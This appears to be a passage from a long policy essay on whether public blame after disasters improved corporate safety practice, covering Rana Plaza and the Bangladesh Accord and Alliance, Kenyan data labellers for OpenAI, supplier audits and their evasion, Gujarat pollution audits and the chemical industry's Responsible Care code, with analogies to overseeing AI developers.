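On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. The building had a permit for commercial use, but its owner had illegally converted it to hold more factories. Many large Western buyers already monitored their suppliers in Bangladesh (Laura Boudreau, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, 2024), so the disaster also discredited their monitoring programmes.

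Workers began to riot two days later. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) reports that some activists abroad called for boycotts, while others wanted brands to stay and "clean up the industry". Within about a week, retailers met campaign groups and created the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement between brands and unions that committed the brands to five years of safety inspections and repairs at their suppliers. About 220 companies signed it, according to *Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, an article from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank.

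Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh because they objected to the unions' role and to a clause that exposed buyers to binding arbitration. In July 2013 they formed their own body, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, with 29 members that included Walmart, Gap and Target. Between 600 and 700 factories supplied its members and employed 1.21 million people.

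The Alliance required all its factories to accept inspections, make repairs and train workers, and a factory that failed to comply lost the business of all 29 members. It suspended 179 factories in five and a half years. The Alliance differed from the Accord mainly in what outsiders could do if a brand broke its promises. Under the Accord, unions could take the brand to arbitration. In 2016 two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands, alleging that they had not made their suppliers fix hazards on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million. The Alliance's members had made more limited binding commitments, including on paying for repairs, and no union could enforce them.

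Unions also had a say in the Accord's inspections. Companies and unions held equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, chaired it. The chief inspector had to be independent of both sides. The Accord had to publish its inspection reports and repair plans for individual factories. The Alliance posted repair plans too, but unions had no contractual right to see them.

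Bossavie and colleagues report that, under both bodies, factory owners paid for most of the repairs. Buyers pressured them to do so while also pushing for lower prices. Some owners raised workers' production targets to recover the money, and some factories closed. The repairs were therefore costly, but the brands that had taken the blame paid only part of the cost.

The Alliance closed on schedule at the end of 2018, and 22 of its 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon. Brands and unions extended the Accord that year and replaced it with an international version in 2021.

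### What changed for garment workers

In the published version of their paper, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey to estimate what happened to workers after the collapse. They compared garment workers with other workers, the districts that contain most export factories with other districts, and the period before April 2013 with the period after. Combining the three comparisons removes changes that affected garment workers nationwide and those that affected everyone in the factory districts.

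Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average worker to about the 79th percentile of the earlier distribution. Wages rose by about 10%.

The wage result reversed part of the 2020 working paper, in which the same economists compared garment workers with people in a weighted mix of other industries, mostly in manufacturing. They found that conditions improved less, by 0.45 standard deviations, and that women's pay rose at first but by 2016 had fallen to about 20% below its level before the collapse. Women were also working about three more hours a week by then. The published estimate deserves more weight, but such a large reversal suggests that the wage result depends heavily on the comparison group.

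The working paper's index of conditions combines sick leave, maternity leave, injuries, abuse and dangers such as fumes or unsafe tools. These matter a great deal to workers, and in early 2013, before the collapse, 37% of women in the industry reported abuse. But the index does not measure whether a building is likely to fall down, and the main purpose of the Accord and the Alliance was to make buildings safer. Bossavie and colleagues cite some evidence on this from focus groups held in 2017. Many workers had seen factories widen exit staircases or set up safety committees, and one man said he could now speak up if he saw a crack in a wall.

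These estimates also do not isolate the effect of shaming. In December 2013, after months of protests, the government raised the garment industry's minimum wage by 77%, to about $68 a month. Bossavie and colleagues measured the combined effect of this increase, the inspections and the brands' new reluctance to buy from factories that subcontract. They acknowledge that the government might have raised the minimum wage even without the disaster, since it had last done so three years earlier. They also did not compare Accord factories with Alliance factories, so their results cannot show whether the binding agreement worked better.

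The effect on jobs is disputed. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates how Bangladesh's garment industry would have developed without the response to the disaster, and concludes that the response left the country with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017. The 2020 working paper found that employment dipped only briefly and had recovered by 2015. Bangladesh's share of world clothing exports rose from 4.2% in 2010 to 6.4% in 2018.

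Both could be partly right, because an industry can grow and still be smaller than it would have been. But a shortfall of more than a quarter is hard to reconcile with steady export growth unless productivity rose sharply or the industry would otherwise have boomed. The fall in the number of factories is easier to believe, because the number of registered factories did drop after the collapse. Bossavie and colleagues attribute this to rule-breaking factories closing and to reorganisation within the industry.

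The new inspections also left out many workers. Bossavie and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of Bangladesh's garment factories in 2015 were unregistered subcontractors, where industry experts believe conditions are worse. Brands that avoid these factories do not necessarily help their workers.

### A randomised trial of safety committees

Boudreau's study gives the clearest evidence of what brands can achieve when they enforce a rule. In July 2013 Bangladesh amended its labour law to require a safety committee of workers and managers in every factory with at least 50 workers. Owners resisted the requirement because they saw it as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules, and then barely enforced them.

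The Alliance decided to enforce the requirement itself, in stages, which let Boudreau randomly choose which factories went first. The trial ran in 2017 and 2018 and covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. At the start, all but one of the factories had a committee on paper, but one in ten of the committees had never met, and another 16% had met only once. The trial tested whether pressure from buyers would reduce this policy–practice decoupling.

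At each of 41 factories, the Alliance gave two workers and two managers two days of training, approved an action plan and then monitored the committee for six months through emails, phone calls and visits. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence moved closer to suspension. The other 43 factories waited until the study ended. Boudreau's team visited each factory three times over about ten months, surveyed workers and managers, and checked safety conditions on the production floor.

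Compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations. Committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments. An index of physical safety and of workers' and managers' awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations, which would move an average factory to about the 56th percentile on a bell curve. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers who sought medical care fell by 15 to 16%. Boudreau found no harm to wages, employment or productivity.

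Meanwhile, factories' official injury registers showed slightly more injuries, mostly minor ones. Boudreau had expected this might happen, because a stronger committee makes workers more willing to report injuries and managers more likely to record them. Someone looking only at the registers might have concluded that the committees made factories more dangerous. AI developers that improve their incident reporting could likewise appear to have become less safe.

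The gains were much larger in factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. If AI companies are similar, outside pressure will help most at developers that already have good internal procedures and least at the ones people are most worried about.

Some months after the intensive monitoring ended, the treated factories still complied better with the law and scored higher on safety, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. The benefit may have been fading, or the study may have had too few factories to detect it. Nobody died at any of the factories during the trial, so it cannot show whether the committees prevent deaths. It also does not measure the effect of the Alliance as a whole, because the factories that had to wait also faced the Alliance's building inspections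 and possible suspension.

Even so, the Alliance was still enforcing a safety rule, with measurable results, more than three years after the Rana Plaza disaster. By then most shoppers had presumably stopped thinking about it.

### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

An AI developer can also be in a brand's position. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, described how OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to Sama, an outsourcing company whose employees in Kenya read and labelled them. Much of it described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in detail. OpenAI needed the labels to build a filter to make ChatGPT less toxic. The lowest-paid workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023).

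The labelling was itself safety work. The filter protected users from disturbing text and OpenAI from embarrassing headlines, but labellers whom users never saw had to read such text.

The article appeared too late to improve these workers' contract. Perrigo reported that Sama had ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a dispute over a separate project to collect violent and sexual images. In January 2023, shortly before publication, Sama announced that it would give up all work with disturbing material, including content moderation for Facebook. About 200 people in Nairobi no longer had to look at such material, but they lost their jobs, and Facebook still needed moderators.

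Perrigo's earlier investigation into the conditions of Facebook's moderators at Sama led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to form a union, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*. The same article credits the OpenAI investigation only with having "energized the conversation".

Three years later, *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) found that Kenyans were still underpaid for the work behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots. Some had organised as the Data Labelers Association to demand better treatment. In November 2026, Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, and blamed lawsuits, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026).

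AI companies rarely publish their agreements with labelling firms, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's later contracts were any better. Nobody seems to have compared data workers' pay before and after the scandal the way Harrison and Scorse did for factory workers. Given Koebler's report, a general improvement in Kenya seems unlikely. Sama's withdrawal also shows how a supplier can escape blame without improving anyone's working conditions, as long as its customers can find another firm to do the work. Labelling needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, so it is probably easier to move than a shoe factory.

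### The five tests

The table applies the tests for real safety work to the main response in each case.

| | Out of public view? | Costly? | Can outsiders check it? | Did it last? | Did the harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay in Indonesia | Mostly, though workers knew | Yes, profits fell | Yes, from government plant data | At least until 1996 | Yes, real wages rose |
| The Accord | No, it published its reports | Yes, mainly for factories | Yes, unions helped to run it | Yes, in renewed form | Probably, but its own share is unknown |
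| The Alliance's safety committees | Mostly | Little measurable cost to factories | Yes, in Boudreau's trial | Compliance did; the safety gain is uncertain | Slightly |
| Sama's withdrawal from disturbing content | No, it announced it | Yes, in contracts and jobs | Partly | Yes, as far as is known | Not for Kenyan data workers in general |

As with audit budgets, cost is a poor guide here to how much a company's response helps workers. Sama's withdrawal was expensive and apparently permanent, but it probably did little for the people who do this work. The safety committees made factories slightly safer at almost no cost that Boudreau could measure.

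### Blame, contracts, unions and law

In Indonesia, raising the legal minimum wage increased pay more than the campaigns did. Harrison and Scorse attribute the higher minimum to pressure from the US government, but activists may have encouraged that pressure. If so, Harrison and Scorse's method understates what activism achieved. Boudreau cites their work as evidence that the campaigns led Indonesia to raise its minimum wage, which is a stronger claim than they make.

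In Bangladesh, blame got brands to act within a week, after years of deadly fires and accidents in garment factories had brought no comparable response. But blame did not determine what the brands agreed to. European and American companies faced similar outrage, and the American companies chose an arrangement that unions could not enforce. If a company under pressure can choose its own response, it may well accept strict rules for its suppliers before it accepts any for itself.

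The disaster and pressure from foreign governments led Bangladesh to pass the law requiring safety committees, but under the law alone the committees hardly met. The brands then made factories comply by threatening to stop ordering from them. This worked partly because the Alliance's members acted together, so a factory could not simply switch from Walmart to Target. A single brand that threatens to leave has less power, and a single AI developer that demands better pay for a labelling firm's workers may have the same difficulty if the firm has plenty of other customers.

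Kenyan data workers have had no equivalent of the Accord. Journalists drew attention to them, but the workers then had to rely on courts and on unions they were still building. Sama's liquidation may leave little money for anyone with a claim against it, so it matters more whether the companies that bought the work are also liable. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial there over the treatment and dismissal of moderators it had never directly employed.

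## What supplier audits detect, miss and change

The Accord was unusual, because most brands that activists shame respond by writing a code of conduct and auditing their suppliers against it. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) reports that brands and industry groups were commissioning hundreds of thousands of audits a year by the mid-2000s. So whether blame has improved factories in general depends largely on whether these audits work.

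### How an audit works

The brand usually decides which factories to audit and whether it or the factory pays. Human Rights Watch, which criticised the industry in a 2022 report, gives prices from $645 to $3,700 per audit. In Hugill and colleagues' sample, 76% of factories knew the audit date in advance.

The clothing retailer Gap mostly uses its own staff to audit suppliers instead of a private firm, but the procedure is typical. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) describes an annual visit of one or two days. The auditors check the building, including its fire exits and ventilation, compare contracts and payroll records with the law, and interview managers and between 5 and 50 workers. They can record more than 700 kinds of violation, each with a severity from low to highest. After the visit, a computer deducts points for each violation,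 and more for repeat offences. The factory then receives a rating and a corrective action plan, which lists what it must fix and by when. Gap's staff help the factory carry out the plan.

Auditors find some problems much more often than others. At Gap, 43% of audits found problems with exit or emergency routes and 36% with protective equipment, but only 9% found a breach of the minimum wage and 4% found verbal abuse. In early 2013, 37% of women in Bangladesh's garment industry reported abuse. Gap buys from many countries, and the two figures may be based on different definitions of abuse. Still, if abuse were anywhere near that common at Gap's suppliers, reliable audits would have found it far more often. This fits the prediction that shaming brands mostly improves what a visitor can see.

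### Fooling the auditor

In 2012 auditors certified that Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, met SA8000, a well-regarded standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, both of which the standard forbids, trapped some of them (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*). A manager who knows when the auditors are coming can unlock the doors for a day, but it is harder to explain how the auditors overlooked the barred windows.

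Advance notice also gives a factory time to remove people. Transparentem collected workers' accounts from India, Myanmar and Malaysia for *Hidden Harm* (2021). At almost all the workplaces it investigated in India and Myanmar, workers said managers hid adolescent employees on the premises during audits or told them to stay away. In Malaysia, it found evidence that recruiters or employers had tried to conceal the excessive fees migrants paid to get their jobs.

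Auditors can't rely on documents either, because many factories keep a second, false set of books to show them. Interviews could expose the false books, but auditors talk to coached workers at the factory rather than at home, where the workers might speak more freely.

In the Chinese province of Guangdong, factories can pay specialists to do all this. *Private regulation of labour standards in global supply chains* (Kuruvilla, Li and Jackson, 2021), a chapter in an International Labour Organization (ILO) book, describes research on 15 consulting firms that help factories pass audits. Some guaranteed a pass from well-known brands. Eight years of one consultant's work logs recorded how consultants coached workers, rented a better-looking factory for the day, found someone suitable to play the manager, and used their connections to persuade auditors to give a pass. They used software to generate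 the false payroll records.

The best estimate of how common such deception is comes from Sarosh Kuruvilla and Ning Li, who examined 40,458 audits that one company had carried out in 13 countries over seven years. About 45% of the audits relied on false or unreliable information, including more than half of the 31,652 in China and India. The share was highest in the toy industry, at 61%, despite the industry's own inspection programme. *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, in The Conversation, summarises the main figures for the general public, and Kuruvilla's book *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021) gives the full analysis.

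Kuruvilla, Li and Jackson explain that an audit counted as unreliable in these figures whether the auditors clearly believed that information was false or only had doubts about it. The figures therefore do not show that auditors caught half of all factories lying. A factory that fooled its auditors completely would have counted as reliable. The true share of misleading audits could be higher or lower.

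The unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, as one would expect if factories were faking their records. A brand that gives more orders to the factories with the best scores may therefore reward those that are best at faking. Kuruvilla, Li and Jackson find it hard to believe that brands don't know about deception on this scale.

### What else affects the result

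Even when nobody lies, the number of violations on an audit report depends partly on who wrote it. Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as their industry, could not distort the results. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it is unlikely to have sent its strictest auditors to the worst factories.

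An average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The table shows how that number changed with the circumstances.

| What differed between audits | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| One of the auditors had been there before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |
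| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more courses | About one more |

Auditors told Short and colleagues that most factory workers are women and talk more openly to other women. Returning auditors may look again at what they noticed last time, or may have become friendly with the managers. Yet when the researchers asked auditing firms how they put teams together, none mentioned gender, and several said that sending the same person back makes the audit quicker and therefore cheaper.

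These effects are real but small. Having the factory pay reduced the average number of violations reported from 6.5 to 5.9, which hardly seems enough to explain why audits so often miss serious abuse. Brands that pay for audits may not always want bad news either.

Short and colleagues also found that auditors recorded fewer violations at each successive audit. They recorded nearly one violation fewer at a factory's second audit than at its first, and 1.3 fewer again at its third. Factories were either fixing their problems or learning what to hide.

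### Do audited factories improve?

In their later study, Hugill and colleagues looked at which factories improved most from one audit to the next. They used 8,677 pairs of audits at 4,940 suppliers. On average, violations fell 22%, from 7.2 to 5.6.

Factories improved more in countries with a free press and many campaign groups. The improvement was 33% under conditions like those in the Philippines, compared with 22% under conditions like Vietnam's. The strength of a country's labour laws made no measurable difference. Factory owners apparently respond to the risk of exposure, even where the state is unlikely to punish them. This is an encouraging sign of what blame can achieve, although countries with a free press differ from others in many ways that the study could only partly take into account.

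More surprisingly, factories improved by 23% after an announced audit and by 19% after an unannounced one, and better-trained auditors led to more improvement only when the audit was announced. Hugill and colleagues interpret notice as a sign of trust that makes managers more willing to listen to the auditor's advice. They accept that announced audits may detect less. In their earlier study, however, unannounced audits found only 0.2 more violations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither result is strong enough to decide whether brands should give notice.

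Both studies share a weakness: they measure factories by what auditors wrote down. A factory that buys better payroll software will seem to improve.

Kuruvilla and colleagues looked for signs that brands' programmes improved compliance with rules on wages, working hours, overtime pay and social security at Chinese factories that supplied a clothing company and a home-goods retailer. Compliance was no better at factories that had higher audit scores, had supplied the buyer for longer or sold it more of their output. Foreign-owned, larger and more remote factories had fewer violations, so the type of factory seems to have mattered more than the buyers' efforts.

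Evidence from Cambodia suggests that publishing audit results improves compliance. Every clothing exporter there must accept inspections from Better Work, a programme run by the ILO and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business. Ang and colleagues (2012) studied the effects of publishing individual factories' results. They linked better compliance both to publication and to having a buyer that cared about its reputation. Hugill and colleagues object that the study relied on market-wide figures, so it cannot explain why one factory improved and another did not. But according to Kuruvilla, Li and Jackson, a later analysis of Better Work's records by the economist Raymond Robertson also found that transparency improved compliance.

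The Cambodian result makes sense if blame works best when it is precise. When audits are confidential, journalists can report that a brand's suppliers have problems, but they can rarely show which factories are the worst or whether those factories have improved.

### Gap's threat to leave

Until mid-2016, Gap gave factories that failed its audits more attention and help, and rarely dropped them. Many researchers recommended this cooperative approach, because threats can make managers hide problems and stop listening to advice. Gap then kept the help, but senior purchasing managers also began attending meetings with failing factories and warning the factories that they could lose Gap's business. Factories usually got a second chance, but those that failed twice in a row were now much more likely to lose their contracts.

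Amengual and Distelhorst used this change to test whether threats work. They had records from 1,366 factories in 33 countries between 2010 and 2019. Factories that fail differ in many ways from factories that pass, so the researchers used regression discontinuity, which concentrates on factories close to the pass mark. If the pass mark were 60, a factory with 59 points would be much like one with 61, except that it had failed. If the first factory then did better at its next audit than the second, failing would probably be the reason.

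The method would not work if managers could aim for a score just above the pass mark. At Gap this was close to impossible, because managers didn't know which workers or payslips the auditors would pick, and even the auditors learned the score only after entering everything into the computer. Amengual and Distelhorst also found no sign that an unusual number of factories had only just passed.

Under the cooperative approach, failing an audit made no difference. From 2010 to 2014, the period with the most data, the estimated effect on a factory's next score was about minus one point, and the data rule out a gain of more than about two. Once Gap threatened to leave, failing raised the next score by 11.6 points, or 0.8 standard deviations, and made a factory 22 percentage points less likely to fail again.

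In the last years of the cooperative approach, failing an audit and getting the help that came with it did not improve a factory's next result. Of the factories that failed, 64% passed the next audit, but factories that had only just passed did equally well. A simpler analysis without that comparison would have made the approach look successful, because a bad result is often followed by a better one anyway. Similarly, an AI developer's products could cause fewer scandals in the year after a terrible one even if blame had no effect.

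Threatened factories also had more reason to lie, and Gap's own auditors might not have caught them. Amengual and Distelhorst therefore repeated the analysis using inspections of Gap suppliers by Better Work, whose inspectors arrive unannounced and generally don't know how Gap grades its suppliers. They again found no effect before the threat and a large one, about 29 points, after it. This estimate relies on only 38 audits near the pass mark, so the true effect could be far smaller, but the result is hard to explain by better lying alone.

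The threat worked on suppliers that had a long relationship with Gap to lose. Factories that had sold to Gap for at least six years improved by about 26 points, while newer suppliers showed no clear improvement. Gap often buys more than a third of a factory's output, so the same threat from a smaller brand might achieve much less. The method also can't show whether factories far below the pass mark try harder or give up. Gap may have changed in other ways around 2016, although the result held without Bangladesh, where the Accord and the Alliance were also operating.

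Blame played a part in Gap's decision. Amengual and Distelhorst attribute the decision to new managers and to the Rana Plaza disaster, after which activists pressed clothing companies harder and Gap's senior managers paid more attention to suppliers. But the threat came three years after the disaster. Until then, Gap had run an audit programme that cost money, employed people who presumably believed in it, and had no measurable effect on the factories that failed its audits.

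### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The strongest experiment on auditing concerns pollution. In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to hire a private firm for an annual audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the state regulator. The rules limited how many plants an audit team could take on and how many years in a row a firm could audit the same plant. Audit firms that filed false reports could lose their licence.

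Nobody thought the audit system worked. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely looked at them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new rules, which ran for two years:

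1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, chosen at random, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew this could happen but not when.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

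The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took unannounced measurements at some of them. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, with 73% just below it, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

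Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to file such a false reading. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

Pollution fell as well. When the researchers measured it at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the overall estimate, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limited those plants' influence.

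The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution most, but the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Less pollution was reaching the rivers, but judging the reform by how many plants obeyed the law would have made it look like a failure.

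Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants can still choose their auditor, an audit firm has reason to be lenient even when someone else pays its fee.

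### The charge that audits protect brands

Critics argue that brands use audits mainly to protect themselves. In the policy brief *Ethical Audits and the Supply Chains of Global Corporations*, LeBaron and Lister write that audits work for corporations but fail workers, and that they deflect pressure for stricter government regulation. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025) goes further, concluding from three case studies that auditing firms actively undermine workers as well as missing abuses.

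ELEVATE, an auditing firm that appears in one of those case studies, has acknowledged that social audits are not designed to detect forced labour or harassment, and it uses anonymous worker surveys to learn about such problems. If that is right, a clean audit is weak evidence for a brand's claim that nobody was forced to work.

The claim that ordinary audits fail workers has strong support from Kuruvilla's figures on unreliable records, Gap's experience before 2016 and the old system in Gujarat. Case studies of terrible failures add detail but can't show how common such failures are, because researchers choose cases where something went wrong.

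Whether audits have kept governments from acting is harder to judge, because none of these studies measures what governments would have done without them. In Gujarat, a court introduced private audits because public inspections had failed, and the reformed audits gave the regulator better information to act on. In Bangladesh, the Alliance enforced a law that the government had largely neglected. Private inspections can evidently support the law as well as replace it. But a brand with a file of passed audits is surely better placed to tell a legislator that the problem is under control.

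### What the effective audits had in common

In Gujarat and at Gap after 2016, the inspected factory had no say over the auditor's income. Removing that influence is probably not enough by itself, since Short and colleagues found that auditors recorded only slightly more violations when the brand paid. The Gujarat reform also stopped plants from choosing their auditors, paid auditors enough to take real measurements, and had someone check their work. An outside evaluator that an AI developer selects and pays would have much the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors before the reform.

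Auditors apparently need independence from the factory more than from the brand. Most of Gap's auditors were Gap employees, and Kuruvilla, Li and Jackson note that companies with in-house auditors seem to get better results. A brand's employees may have good reason to find out the truth about a supplier's factory. An AI developer's employees who test their own company's model are closer to factory staff inspecting their own factory.

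A bad audit result also had consequences, since Gujarat's regulator could close a plant and Gap could take its orders elsewhere. But a study that Kuruvilla, Li and Jackson cite found no link between compliance and orders at another global company. Factories with mediocre records were getting more business, and those that were improving were getting less. Managers there would have learned quickly that following the code of conduct did not win orders.

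Threats seem to work better when a supplier can also count on future business. Kuruvilla, Li and Jackson describe a retailer that gave its suppliers five years to reach a required standard and guaranteed to keep buying from them in the meantime, and compliance improved. This may be hard to copy in Bangladesh, where the average relationship between a clothing buyer and a supplier lasts only two years, according to Amengual and Distelhorst. A factory that expects to lose the customer has little reason to spend money on meeting the standard.

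In Better Work's records, factories where workers can form unions and bargain collectively comply significantly better with the rest of the code. The union may not be the cause, since good employers may be more willing to accept one. But a union can report a locked exit on any day of the year, while auditors visit for only a day or two, and a union is harder for managers to coach than a frightened employee. Auditors are also poor at noticing when factories suppress unions, and they record few violations despite plenty of evidence that these are routine. Workers may need continued outside support to keep their voice. In Lesotho, they gained more of a voice while Better Work was there and lost it after the programme stopped.

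Even a well-designed audit examines only the factory. When the ILO surveyed 1,454 suppliers worldwide, it found that buyers' low prices, short deadlines and inaccurate specifications led to lower wages and longer hours. Nike, for example, discovered that its own purchasing practices had caused illegal overtime at its suppliers. An auditor can add the overtime to the factory's corrective action plan, but doesn't visit the brand's purchasing department, where people could prevent it.

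## What chemical and nuclear companies did after disasters

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputations of chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. Those companies could not distance themselves from a competitor the way a clothing brand can drop a factory that embarrasses it. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that, in the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

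### Shared reputation

When the public can't tell companies apart, each company benefits from its competitors' care and has less reason to pay for its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident at any one of ten chemical companies costs all ten $100 million each. A precaution that costs a company $3 million lowers its own risk of an accident by one percentage point. This saves the company only $1 million on average, so it won't take the precaution. If all ten take it, each spends $3 million and avoids an expected loss of $10 million. But a company gains $2 million more if it skips the precaution while the other nine take it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, connects this free riding to the harm that failures of self-regulation often do to the whole industry.

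A trade association can try to solve the problem by requiring precautions of every member. Jennifer Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Blame therefore seems to produce codes, but King and Lenox point to a weakness in codes that begin this way. Fishermen who catch too much run out of fish, whatever the public thinks of them. Chemical companies, however, suffer from their pollution mostly when it damages their reputation, so their association can protect them by improving public opinion without reducing the pollution.

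### Responsible Care

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1989, four years after its Canadian counterpart, and made it a condition of membership. The code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices. It required companies to run certain programmes but set no standards for their results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but chose their own targets, and King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

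To find out whether members became cleaner, King and Lenox used the emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They could not simply compare totals, because a large fibre factory will emit more than a small maker of industrial gases, however well its managers run it. They made three adjustments:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency response under federal law. That is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.
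2. For each narrow branch of the industry and each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit.
3. They scored each plant by how far it departed from that estimate, and averaged the scores of a company's plants, giving larger plants more weight.

Before standardisation, a plant's score was

E − (a + bs + cs²)

where E is its toxicity-weighted emissions, s is its number of employees, and a, b and c are the values that best fit the plants in its branch that year. A positive score means that the plant was dirtier than others of its kind.

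Companies with positive scores were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were large and well-known ones. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The safest reading is that membership did not help. Over the same period the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that Responsible Care had not caused.

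Non-members also began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not signed it. If so, it did some good, though not in the way the association intended. A manager at Georgia-Pacific, a member company, told The Duke Chronicle that the company believed in the programme's goals, but could give no specifics about its compliance (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

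A later paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, supports King and Lenox's main result but criticises their method. Companies choose whether to join the programme, so if those that find it hardest to cut pollution join to get advice, members will look bad even when the programme helps them. King and Lenox also relied partly on companies' reports of how their output had changed, which are unreliable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

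Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. This method works only if better techniques don't spread from one plant to the other, and the researchers checked that assumption statistically.

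The study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Plants owned by Responsible Care members showed no reduction in air pollution relative to otherwise similar plants, and in several versions of the analysis their air pollution was 7–9% higher. The average plant was improving by about 6% a year, so an increase of that size would have cancelled roughly a year's progress. The program looks much more effective in the raw figures, where members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for non-members.

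Both studies measured routine emissions, but the industry had become notorious because of an accident, Bhopal. Major accidents are too rare to compare in this way. Responsible Care may have improved emergency planning without either study detecting it. The results also apply only to the years before 2002, when the programme had no independent certification.

The national commission that investigated the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill viewed Responsible Care more favorably. It cited research that found executives of leading companies pressed others to adopt the codes and follow them. That may well be true. The emissions data cannot show whether members adopted the codes and ignored them or followed them faithfully without reducing pollution.

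### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

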